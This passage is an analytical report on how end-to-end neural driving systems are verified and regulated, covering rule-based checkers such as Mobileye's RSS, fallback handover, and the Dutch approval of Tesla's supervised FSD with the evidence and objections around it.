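- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

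If each part fails once in 1,000 decisions and the failures are independent, the combination fails at most about three times in a million. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state the same result under the same condition.

Mobileye's design is only partly a case of a checker supervising an end-to-end driver. Its main system produces a readable description of the scene and uses RSS to separate acceptable manoeuvres from unacceptable ones. Mobileye's network can also output driving commands directly, but the presentation treats that output as a redundant component with a fairly high failure rate.

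Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz pair an end-to-end stack with a classical one. The reference design by Pitale and colleagues at Nvidia, with the monitor, evaluator and arbiter described earlier, illustrates how checks can surround an end-to-end planner, but it doesn't describe the Mercedes-Benz system. In the team's fault tree, some failures that could have caused an accident on their own would now do so only in combination with a second failure. Part of the monitor is a learned network that checks that the trajectory fits the command, so the checker is only partly rule-based, and the learned part needs its own evidence.

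The table sets out the position for all four designs.

| Design | What the documents establish | What is promised or still open |
|---|---|---|
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Approval for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and a method for combining the sensor channels | Actual failure rates, because the published figures are illustrative |
| GM compound AI | The main parts and how they connect | Easier validation, stronger safety, and one system for everything from basic driver assistance to driverless cars |
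| Mobileye | The mathematics of RSS and of the fusion rules, with their assumptions | Cars that never cause an accident |
| Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz | The checks in Nvidia's reference design | How well those checks work, and how closely the production system resembles them |

Of the four systems, these documents report an approval only for BMW's. That approval is useful evidence that authorities will accept neural networks inside a redundant design, but the networks in the published example track objects, while simple code decides when to brake. The approval is weaker evidence that authorities would accept a network that chooses the car's path, and it is no evidence about driving on city streets. McKinsey forecasts that supervisory safety layers could speed up the use of end-to-end models at Levels 3 and 4.

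Mobileye said that RSS guarantees a car will never cause an accident, and that it believed such cars would be responsible for accidents 1,000 times less often than human-driven ones. The guarantee covers the choice of manoeuvre, but not errors such as a sensor missing a pedestrian. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets a more modest minimum. The system should fail no more often than human drivers do and should eliminate unreasonable risk, and the company should be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

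### False alarms and over-cautious rules

A checker can also cause accidents. If it brakes hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there, the car behind may not stop in time. BMW's method therefore treats unnecessary hard braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement.

The simplest way to avoid missing a danger is to brake whenever any sensor detects one. With three sensors, this triples the probability of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. If each sensor raises one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the car brakes unnecessarily about three times in 1,000 hours. If two sensors have to agree, this falls to about three times in a million hours, provided that the false alarms are independent. However, the car then misses a real danger whenever two sensors miss it, rather than only when all three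 do.

Engineers can also make each sensor wait until it has detected an object several times. This removes many ghosts but delays braking for real objects. Werling and colleagues met this problem in an example where the vehicle ahead swerves around one that has stopped partly in the car's lane. The waiting time was the main cause of late reactions, but the team couldn't remove it without causing too much false braking. Lowering the system's top speed would have made it available to drivers too rarely. Fleet data showed that vehicles stop between lanes because the next lane is congested, so the team limited how much faster the car may travel than the traffic beside it. This solution came from studying one scenario closely and would not help in many others.

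Even with perfect sensors, a rule can forbid sensible driving. In the example at 20 m/s, a gap of 43 metres is more than two seconds of travel, and in dense traffic other drivers would often move into it. The safe gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the car behind is sure to brake at 6 m/s² or more, instead of 4, the gap falls to 24 metres. If the car ahead might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it rises from 43 to 48. If the car ahead could stop instantly, the gap would be 68 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such a rule would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

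Under this proposal, regulators would choose the values the checker assumes, such as how hard a car ahead can brake. This would make the compromise between safety and traffic flow public, and every developer could test against the same numbers. However, the proof would protect people only when those assumptions held. A regulator who set maximum braking at 8 m/s² would accept that the checker may fail when a car ahead brakes harder.

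RSS is more flexible than a list of traffic rules. Mobileye explains that if an object suddenly appears in front of the car, the car must swerve into the next lane if it can do so without causing another crash, even if this breaks a rule about lane markings. A checker that strictly enforced lane markings would forbid the manoeuvre. But safe distances don't cover everything that matters. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz note that a network trained on human driving may learn to roll through stop signs, because most drivers do. At an empty junction this violates no safe distance, so the checker would need a separate rule to catch it.

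The assumptions have a harder problem with the child behind the van. The RSS paper's example values require the car to be able to brake without coming within 50 centimetres of a pedestrian standing in view on a residential road. But if a parked vehicle hides the pedestrian, the paper lets the car assume that nobody will suddenly cut in front of it. Mobileye defends this kind of compromise by arguing that a car slow enough to stop for any child who might dart out would block the street, and that no human drives so slowly.

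That is true of the extreme case, but careful drivers do slow down somewhat beside parked vans, especially near a school. UN Regulation 185 uses a competent and careful driver as its standard, and a car could comply with this version of RSS yet approach faster than such a driver would. The EU regulation also requires the system to anticipate hidden pedestrians. A developer can add a stricter rule about speed near parked vehicles, which an authority can read and judge. With an end-to-end system that has no explicit rules, the authority could only test how much the car slows down.

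### Handing over control

The fallback has to start from whatever speed and position the learned driver has reached. The RSS proof begins with a safe gap and requires the car to respond as soon as the gap becomes unsafe, so detection, checking and the switch to the fallback must all fit within the response time. If the switch adds 0.3 seconds in the earlier example, the safe gap grows from 43 to 55 metres. A checker that still used the old response time would accept gaps up to 12 metres too short.

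The Nvidia reference design checks a path before the car follows it, which reduces this risk. BMW's production system also monitors the car's current state. If that state violates the safety limits calculated from two or more individual sensor channels, the car switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

The car also needs a way to decide which system controls the brakes, which the Volvo in the Tempe crash lacked. An arbiter makes that decision, but everything then depends on it. Werling and colleagues keep their arbiter simple enough to treat as deterministic, so the standard's ordinary software methods suit it well.

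The choice of fallback affects how much evidence the developer needs. Braking to a stop in the lane is easy to specify and test, but a stationary car on a motorway is a new hazard. A second complete driving system can steer to a safer place, but the developer then has to validate two drivers and the switch between them. Testers also need to start the fallback in situations the learned driver has already mishandled, because that is when it will take over.

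Each handover at least leaves a record. Werling and colleagues give the example of a team that works day and night to analyse every emergency stopping manoeuvre across the fleet. If these stops cluster on one stretch of road, the company can immediately shut the function down there, before anyone knows why the cars are stopping.

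## What happened when Tesla sought European approval for an end-to-end system?

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Level 2 Tesla system in which a neural network steers, accelerates and brakes in towns as well as on motorways. The driver must supervise the system but doesn't have to hold the wheel. The network uses eight cameras, and Tesla trained it end to end to imitate good human driving. Tesla called the system FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, and has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

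FSD didn't comply with the UN rules for driver assistance, so Tesla had to ask for exemptions. Some of the conflicts involved the neural network, but most came from what Tesla wanted the car to do.

### UN Regulation No. 171 and the Article 39 route

UN Regulation No. 171 keeps the driver responsible. It also restricts when the car may start a manoeuvre by itself, how hard it may corner and how fast it may go, and requires it to tell drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. Governments extend the regulation through numbered series of amendments. Tesla measured its system against the 01 series, and the 02 series was forthcoming when RDW gave its approval. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), a letter to the European Commission, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, argues that FSD appears to go beyond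 even the 02 series.

Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's law on vehicle approval, offers a way round such conflicts for new technologies. A national authority can grant provisional approval valid only in its own country, though other member states can choose to recognise it. The authority then asks the Commission to authorise the system for the whole EU. The system must provide an equivalent level of safety, as Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026).

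Member states vote on the request in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If they approve the exemption, Article 40 obliges the Commission to start adapting the rules for all manufacturers, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171.

### Tesla's five requests

Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence for regulators, gives three reasons why FSD can't comply with the regulation. One is that the network chooses its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla calls incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". The other two are that the regulation restricts what the car may do and the conditions in which it may do it. Tesla says these restrictions would discourage people from using a system that makes roads safer.

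The argument about determinism is weak. A limit on speed or cornering applies to the car's behaviour, and engineers can check a proposed path against it without knowing how the network chose the path. Training alone doesn't guarantee that a network will stay within the limit, so Tesla might have to retrain it or add a constraint. That would cost money and might make the driving less smooth, but it is possible. None of the five requests is for an exemption from describing the software or explaining its decisions.

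Tesla asked for permission to start manoeuvres such as lane changes on highways without telling the driver to hold the wheel, provided that a camera can monitor the driver. The conflict with the rules comes from this hands-off feature, since Tesla's network could also drive while the driver held the wheel. RDW points out that BMW already has an approval for hands-off motorway driving with automated lane changes, and that Ford used Article 39 for its hands-off system, BlueCruise.

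Tesla asked for the same freedom to manoeuvre without the driver's confirmation on all other roads. A car in a town constantly has to pass parked vans, choose lanes and turn at junctions, so confirming each manoeuvre would save the driver little effort compared with steering. A modular system that drove in towns would have the same problem. The architecture may matter indirectly, since developers favour end-to-end networks partly because they cope with messy streets, which makes a system that drives in towns more tempting to sell.

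Tesla also asked that the car be allowed to start a manoeuvre even when it has just warned the driver for inattention. The architecture is a minor reason for this request, because a network that outputs only a path needs extra software to recognise a manoeuvre before the car can hold it back. The EU's duty to record lane changes creates a similar need. Tesla supports the request by reporting that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America over two months followed a warning within seven seconds, though that is still about 13 million. If so few lane changes follow a warning, blocking them would also inconvenience drivers very little.

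The cornering request is the one most closely linked to training. A car travelling at speed *v* round a bend of radius *r* accelerates sideways at *v*²/*r*. A limit of 3 m/s² would therefore restrict it to √(3 × 20) ≈ 7.7 m/s, or 28 km/h, on a roundabout of radius 20 metres. Many people drive faster than that, and a network that imitates them will too. But a few lines of code could calculate *v*²/*r* along the proposed path and slow the car before the bend. Tesla says that FSD "already rarely exceeds the regulatory threshold". On European roads other than highways, its test cars reached 3 m/s² 304 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 5 kilometres, compared with 1,087 times per 1,000 miles for Tesla owners driving manually.

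Finally, Tesla wanted the car to be able to exceed the speed limit it had detected, to match surrounding traffic. Tesla presents this as a way to correct for limits the car has misread. The car was above the detected limit in 680 samples from European test drives, and it was faster than the median of the surrounding traffic in only 12 of them. The samples show that FSD kept pace with other cars, but not how often the detected limit was wrong or how often everyone was speeding. The maximum speed is a setting that engineers can lower whatever kind of software is driving.

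### Two billion miles in North America

Tesla's largest data set comes from customers in North America, who drove 1.9 billion miles with FSD between January and October 2025. Tesla counted a collision as major if it set off an airbag or a similar restraint. Tesla attributed the collision to FSD if the system had been active at any time in the previous five seconds, so a crash still counted if the driver took over at the last moment. The table gives major collisions per million miles. The manually driven Teslas all had automatic emergency braking and other active safety features.

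| Type of road | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Arterial road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector road | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

The crash rate with FSD in North America was between 40% and 69% lower than with manual driving there, depending on the road. It was the same as the rate for manual driving in Europe on highways, and statistically indistinguishable from it on local streets. The European comparison puts FSD at a disadvantage, because manually driven Teslas crash far more often in North America than in Europe. But a European authority can't determine from the North American figures alone how much safety FSD would add in Europe.

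Tesla itself lists the main weaknesses of the comparison. It separates the data by road type but not by traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day or difficulty of the situation. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla accepts that the results show associations, not cause and effect.

Differences in weather could make FSD look safer than it is. Suppose crashes are four times as common in bad weather, and FSD is exactly as safe as manual driving in any given weather. If 20% of manual miles but only 5% of FSD miles are in bad weather, the average crash rates relative to good weather are 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 for manual driving and 0.95 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 for FSD. FSD would then appear 28% safer. Weather alone is unlikely to explain a 69% gap, but several such differences could add up.

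Tesla's study of lane changes addresses part of the problem by including only cars whose owners had opted in to FSD. Over about seven weeks, Tesla recorded 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones. The difference is large, but the owners still decided when to use the system. The rate is also per lane change, so a system that makes many easy ones will look safer.

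### Test drives in Europe

Tesla reports that its own engineering drivers covered more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collision caused by FSD. Its dashboard later showed 993,940 miles. At the rates Tesla gives for ordinary European owners, 793,000 miles on a similar mix of roads would produce just under one collision, major or minor. Those owners would have roughly a 40% chance of having none, so the clean record is weak evidence that FSD is safer. The seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the evidence for Reuters also judged the mileage too small and objected to the use of professional drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

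With so few crashes to count, Tesla used indirect signs of danger, including emergency braking, hard cornering, and use of the horn and indicators. The researchers considered horn and indicator use poor measures of crash risk. Hard braking is a better measure, but its relation to crash rates isn't well established.

On European highways, automatic emergency braking activated 7.6 times per million miles with FSD, compared with 113 times in manually driven Teslas. The advantage seen elsewhere didn't appear on local streets, where the rates were 683 with FSD and 654 with manual driving. The local-street rate for FSD comes from only 37 activations, so the true rate could be a good deal lower or higher.

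Tesla also tested FSD repeatedly on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. It says it hadn't trained the network on these routes, which it chose for their difficult junctions, roundabouts and crossings. Each encounter with one of these features counted as a test. The car failed if the safety driver had to intervene to keep the drive safe or legal.

| Feature | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
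|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 233,021 | 2,267 | 99.0% |
| Crosswalks | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| Roundabouts | 6,974 | 74 | 98.9% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Bus lanes to avoid | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |

Tesla reports no safety-critical events in any of these tests. The total comes from 611 drives along only six routes, so the car met the same junctions repeatedly, which makes the total less impressive. There were nearly four failures per drive, or about one every 10 kilometres, although a single intervention at a junction with lights and a crossing might count as several failures. This is a useful test of competence in supervised driving, and it gives an authority more detail than the mileage does because it shows where the system is weak.

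### What RDW did and what it approved

According to RDW, it began a joint test programme with Tesla about 18 months before the decision. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy cities and extreme weather, and more than 1,000 test runs. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of FSD driving in Europe. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed the company's statistics.

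RDW compared European test cars running FSD with recent Teslas that lacked it and met European safety rules. This avoids the difference between American and European roads, but 1.8 million kilometres is too short to compare crash rates with any precision. RDW presumably based its conclusion more on its test drives, indirect measures and driver monitoring. It doesn't mention any inspection of the network's internal workings in its explanations of the approval.

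The approval covers a driver assistance system. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over immediately, and sensors check where they are looking and whether their hands are free. If a driver repeatedly fails to pay attention, the system gives warnings and eventually locks itself temporarily. In its first announcement, RDW called FSD safer than other driver assistance systems because of this strict monitoring. After a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW made the more cautious claim that FSD was "at least as safe".

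RDW also stresses that European and American cars run different software with different functions, and that the two versions are not comparable. If so, Tesla's 1.9 billion American miles and its American crashes are both weak evidence about the version RDW approved. An outsider can't tell how different the versions are without seeing what Tesla changed.

RDW increased the required reporting from once a year to once a month. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the European rate for manual driving, Tesla owners would have about four airbag collisions over that distance. A record of none would be mildly encouraging, but the meaning of the reported result depends on what RDW counts as relevant.

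Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self driving safety data ahead EU vote* reports later figures from Tesla, covering April to August in five countries. Cars with FSD had 12 collisions and manually driven cars had 627. Comparing the safety of the two groups requires dividing each count by the distance that group drove.

### Objections and replies

ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* objects mainly that drivers supervising a system pay less attention the more capable it appears, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not remove it. ETSC cites the NTSB, which found that overreliance on assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. It also cites two open NHTSA investigations into FSD, one into failures to detect or warn about degraded cameras, for instance in glare, and the other into traffic violations such as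 running red lights.

ETSC sent RDW nine questions, including how the system deals with a driver holding a phone, whether RDW had tested it at night and in other member states, and how RDW had assessed driver overconfidence after weeks or months of use. It also asked for evidence of benefits beyond those of the crash-avoidance systems that EU law already requires. That is a harder test than matching other assistance systems, and probably a more relevant one for judging whether the technology will save lives.

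Tesla has some evidence on driver attention. With FSD, its European engineering drivers made a relevant mirror or window check before 92% of lane changes in each direction, compared with 91% to the left and 81% to the right when driving manually. But these drivers are trained to supervise the system. In North America, signs of fatigue on highways were a third as frequent with FSD, though drivers again chose when to use it. Neither result shows how ordinary owners behave after six months without incident.

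The group also objects to the procedure. Because of Article 40, the committee vote would in effect decide whether hands-off driving in towns becomes a European norm, yet the committee meets in private and outsiders have no formal way to take part. ETSC wants a public discussion first. Britain and Japan have also asked for a pause in the UN's work on driver assistance while countries gain experience with the systems already allowed.

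Much of the supporting data remains confidential, as Reuters reported in August in *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. RDW replies that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information during type approval and that it is as open as the law allows.

Reuters has also criticised how Tesla lobbied for approval. In June, *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had given Swedish and Dutch regulators its own American safety statistics. On one slide, Tesla claimed that cars with FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as American drivers do. Ten of the eleven researchers Reuters consulted called the material misleading marketing, according to newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026).

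Their criticisms are well founded. IT之家's *为拿FSD欧洲许可，特斯拉被指提交了夸大的安全数据* (2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, reports that Tesla compared crashes that set off its own airbags with all American crashes, including minor ones, and compared its new cars with a much older national fleet. Electrek's *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* notes that Tesla's claim that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives assumes a Tesla with FSD replaces every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles. The dashboard avoids the worst of these errors because it compares only crashes that set off airbags, and only among Teslas. But all seven researchers who reviewed it for Reuters said that it provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

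Reuters concluded from emails between Tesla and RDW that the company had repeatedly tried to reduce the intensity of the review and had some success in setting the test methods. Five experts on regulating automated vehicles who read the emails were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW answered that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and doesn't compromise its independence. It had earlier said that its decisions don't rely on marketing or outside statistics. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions. An authority has to work closely with a developer to test a system this complicated, so the emails don't show that RDW reached the wrong conclusion. But other countries have relied heavily on RDW's work, so it's a problem that neither they nor the public can fully check it.

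### The vote in December

By early December 2026, twelve EU states had recognised the Dutch approval, according to Jakobi, while Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) puts the number at nearly a dozen. They include Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Lithuania, the Czech Republic and Italy. Most are smaller countries, and Germany is not among them.

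France at first said that it would oppose the system in its existing form because of concerns about speed and driver monitoring, and in September it announced its own tests. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla made several changes:

- It cut the most that a driver can set the car to exceed the posted limit from 50% to 10%, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts.
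- Drivers have to hold the wheel above 130 km/h.
- The system warns inattentive drivers earlier.
- The name no longer includes "Full Self-Driving".

These changes affect the product and the supervision of the driver, and none requires a readable network, a separate checker or a modular design. The authorities' known objections were also about the car's speed and the driver's attention. This supports the view that the conflict with Regulation 171 was more about the product than the architecture.

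The committee discussed the application at two meetings without voting. The draft agenda for the next meeting is the first to list a possible vote, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the Commission had confirmed the date as 15 December. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, but according to a letter from the Commission, everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary before approval.

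On 4 December the French transport minister said France would vote in favour. His ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. France's support makes the population threshold much easier to reach, but it doesn't guarantee that the proposal will pass. If it fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

### How much of the safety argument rests on the driver?

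The SAE level describes how the manufacturer divides responsibility between the car and the driver, not how capable the software is. Tesla says this too, and adds that judging FSD only by how well it carries out manoeuvres would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design". The safety case includes the driver, the monitoring system and the instructions to owners, so the collision rates measure the network and the driver together.

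Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and the driver fails to correct one in 1,000 of them. Together, the network and driver have one uncorrected mistake per million miles. Without a driver, the network would have to make 1,000 times fewer mistakes to match that rate. The case for safety in this example depends mostly on the driver's corrections, and evidence about the two together can't show how good the network is by itself.

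The same arithmetic explains ETSC's concern. If Tesla cuts the network's mistake rate to a tenth, but drivers relax and miss one mistake in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the rate of uncorrected mistakes doesn't change. The driver is a kind of redundant channel and, like the sensor channels discussed earlier, isn't independent of the system being checked. The monitoring system can detect closed eyes or a head turned away, but not whether a driver looking straight at the road has noticed that the car is about to run a red light.

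In the fixed-route tests, a trained driver dealt with all 2,267 failures, which is how a Level 2 system is supposed to work. In a driverless car, nobody could have intervened in the 191 stop-sign failures. Some of those might have ended harmlessly at an empty junction, but because the driver stepped in, the data can't show how many.

RDW's decision is good evidence that a European authority will accept a largely opaque end-to-end network in a supervised car, based on road tests, data and close monitoring of the driver. It isn't evidence that the same network would be approved without supervision. Tesla would have to apply for that under the separate rules for driverless vehicles, and its safety case couldn't rely on a supervising driver.

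## Have verification demands changed what developers build?

Verification demands seem to affect what developers add around a driving network more than whether they use one. Waymo, for instance, replaced many small specialised modules with a few large networks, which are harder to inspect, and added a separate system that checks their output. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to regulators and safety standards, because most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products.

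If compliance drove architecture, several things should be visible:

- Driverless cars would be hybrids more often than supervised cars, because their safety case can't rely on a human driver.
- Hybrids would be more common where an authority approves cars before sale than where manufacturers certify their own.
- Developers would change their designs after the rules changed.
- Developers would give regulation or verification as a reason.

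### What developers have built

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driver that the company trains end to end. The driver's parts pass unlabelled internal values to one another, but it also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model, handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that looks clear. The whole system is a hybrid because a separate validation layer in the car checks each trajectory.

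Waymo began with separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that arrangement "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes impossible to maintain at scale. The move to larger networks therefore took Waymo away from the design that is easiest to verify piece by piece. The document also calls the validation layer "non-negotiable" for Level 4. This layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws but is itself AI-based. A short set of readable rules would have been the more obvious choice if Waymo had built the layer mainly to produce the evidence that ISO 26262 calls for.

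Tesla is betting on a camera-only, end-to-end system for full autonomy, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Tesla's American robotaxis have driven one million miles without supervision. Neither article shows whether Tesla adds a separate checker when the cars drive unsupervised.

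Wayve, a London company, sells an end-to-end driving system to carmakers. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that the system also produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths. Wayve's and Waymo's designs are therefore more alike than their slogans make them sound. The main documented difference is that Waymo's check is a separate system, while Wayve's map comes from the driving software itself.

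Two of Wayve's customers will use its system alongside technology of their own. Nissan will pair it with lidar-based software called Ground Truth Perception from the 2027 fiscal year, according to CleanTechnica's *Nissan to Launch the Next Generation of Autonomous Driving Technology* (2025). Mercedes-Benz will use Wayve for supervised driving within two years but already sells Drive Pilot, a separate Level 3 system, according to Popa's *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* (2026).

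In China, Volkswagen's driving software comes from CARIZON, which began as a joint venture with the Chinese company Horizon Robotics. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen is testing Level 3 cars in Hefei. The company says its simulator does the equivalent of 5 million kilometres of safety testing a day, based on about 30 million recorded scenes, and that it wants to double this. That is a large investment in evidence, but these figures don't show whether the driving software is modular or end-to-end. The open-source version of Baidu's Apollo, the other Chinese example, was one of the modular systems in the simulation studies described earlier, though Baidu's own robotaxis may run something different.

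| Developer | Architecture | Automation level | Market | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driver trained end to end, with readable outputs and a separate AI-based check | Level 4 | United States | Safety at scale, plus better simulation and training |
| Tesla | End-to-end, cameras only | Level 2 and driverless | Level 2 in Europe and North America; driverless in the United States | Humanlike reasoning |
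| Wayve | End-to-end, with a safety map | Supervised; Levels 3 and 4 planned | Britain, and carmakers worldwide | Adapts quickly to new cities and cars |
| Nissan | Wayve's driver plus Nissan's lidar perception | Supervised | Japan first | Collision avoidance |
| CARIZON (Volkswagen) | Unclear | Level 3, in testing | China | Volkswagen says the cars meet mandatory safety design standards |
| Baidu, open-source Apollo | Modular | Research and development | China | Unclear |
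| GM | Driver trained end to end, with readable outputs and guardrails | Basic assistance to driverless | United States | Validation, explaining behaviour to regulators, and a need for less data |
| Mobileye | Separate sensor channels and explicit safety rules | Assistance to driverless | International | Redundancy, and less data needed to validate perception |
| Mercedes-Benz | Wayve's driver for assistance; Drive Pilot separately | Level 2 planned; Level 3 on sale | Level 3 in Germany | Assistance in towns as well as on motorways |

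### Are driverless cars more often hybrids?

Mercedes-Benz fits the expected pattern fairly well, because it is using Wayve's opaque network where a human supervises it. The Wayve-based system will drive across whole cities while the driver keeps watching. Drive Pilot lets the driver look away at up to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand motorway lane, behind another vehicle and above 4°C. But the split may simply reflect which technology was ready first, since the German authority cleared Drive Pilot for 95 km/h in December 2024, almost two years before Mercedes-Benz and Wayve announced their production agreement.

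Wayve also plans to add equipment for higher levels of automation. Its next development platform will have a sensor and system architecture for Levels 3 and 4 that "aligns with industry standards", according to Autonomous Vehicle International. *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025) describes a ride near Stuttgart in a car with cameras all round and radar mainly at the front. Wayve may add side and rear radar in later, more automated versions. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's announcement of Wayve's latest funding describes one AI platform for everything from hands-off to eyes-off driving. On these accounts, Wayve will keep its learned driver and change the equipment around it.

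Two cases don't fit the pattern. Tesla uses an end-to-end driving system in cars with nobody supervising them, and Nissan is adding a second kind of perception to a car whose driver must supervise it.

GM further complicates the comparison between driverless and supervised cars. Agarwal says that its products share a core architecture, although their validation requirements and operational design domains differ. A GM car with basic driver assistance could therefore have guardrails designed for a driverless car, because one shared system costs less than several separate ones. Strict demands on a company's most automated product could then shape all its cars, and the comparison would miss that effect.

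Even if what developers build matched the pattern perfectly, verification demands might not be the reason. A driverless car has nobody to correct its mistakes, so a sensible developer would add checks whether or not anyone asked for evidence.

### Does prior approval produce more hybrids?

Two of the clearest hybrids, Waymo's and GM's, come from companies based in the United States, where no federal authority approves the software in advance. This suggests that type approval has not strongly affected architecture, but the evidence is not decisive, because some states require permits for driverless services, NHTSA can investigate afterwards, and a company may design for markets it hopes to enter later.

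Tesla provides the closest comparison of one developer under both regulatory systems. None of its known changes for European governments required a different architecture, though it may have made others that outsiders can't see.

In the United States, Tesla self-certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs, its purpose-built robotaxis, and NHTSA is now investigating the company. Tesla's competitor Zoox petitioned the agency instead and received approval in July, Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. The federal standards don't yet specify how an automated system must drive, so certifying the cars gave Tesla no reason to alter its network.

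Tesla did not need a long driverless record either. On the 2013 figures used earlier, human drivers have 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, so they have a 46% chance of driving a million miles without one. Even a first million miles without a reported injury would therefore be weak evidence that Tesla's robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

Developers can also respond to a demand for evidence by keeping a person in the car. Britain opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026. When Wayve and Uber launched their London service in September, they used ordinary private hire licences, which legally require a human in the car, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Wayve (2026) calls the rides "supervised". The company may have needed more time to prepare a driverless service for reasons unrelated to the permit, but adding a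 person let it start carrying passengers without adding a second software stack.

China would be a good place to look for an effect on architecture, since the government must approve a vehicle model before it can be sold. Lambert reports that Volkswagen received a test permit under what the company calls the country's strictest Level 3 framework, but the permit only allows testing, and Volkswagen hasn't said which authority issued it. The permit and an open-source version of Apollo give no basis for saying that Chinese approval favours one architecture.

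### Have designs changed after the rules did?

The largest rule change, UN Regulation No. 185, is too recent to have had much effect. It is not yet binding, and Waymo had already described its validation layer in December 2025, six months before governments voted for the text. Mobileye's safety rules date from 2017. Both designs came before the regulation was adopted, but it could still have influenced them, because developers can prepare for a regulation while governments are drafting it.

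Companies also try to influence the rules. Wayve and the University of Warwick developed a framework for testing the data sets used in self-driving, and a Warwick professor presented it to the UN working party on automated vehicles, according to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). The framework addresses the need for better evidence without changing the car's architecture. Axios points out that Waymo wants regulators to adopt safety standards that would also protect its head start. If regulators eventually require what a company already does, its design will look like a result of the rules, even though the company influenced them.

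Official pressure has led to some documented changes, but these corrected particular behaviours within existing systems and did not change the architecture. Tesla limited how far above the speed limit drivers can set its European cars to travel. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to retain an object's past positions.

The influence of standards is easier to see in the car's computer. McKinsey reports that specialised AI processors are taking over most of the processing in end-to-end systems, while conventional processors still manage safety-critical functions, particularly where a system must comply with an ASIL. It also reports that many experts don't expect high-performance end-to-end systems to use chiplet-based processors, which are assembled from several smaller chips, until safety validation methods and other tools mature. In these cases, verification limits the hardware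 engineers use to run the network, but it doesn't stop them from choosing an end-to-end driver.

### What reasons do developers give?

GM gives the most direct answer. Agarwal lists three main demands on an architecture: data efficiency, the ability to inspect the system, and how well engineers can validate and certify it. He says that readable outputs and guardrails make the car's behaviour explainable to "engineers and regulators", but also that a purely end-to-end system needs more data to reach a given level of performance. GM might therefore have chosen the same hybrid even without regulators.

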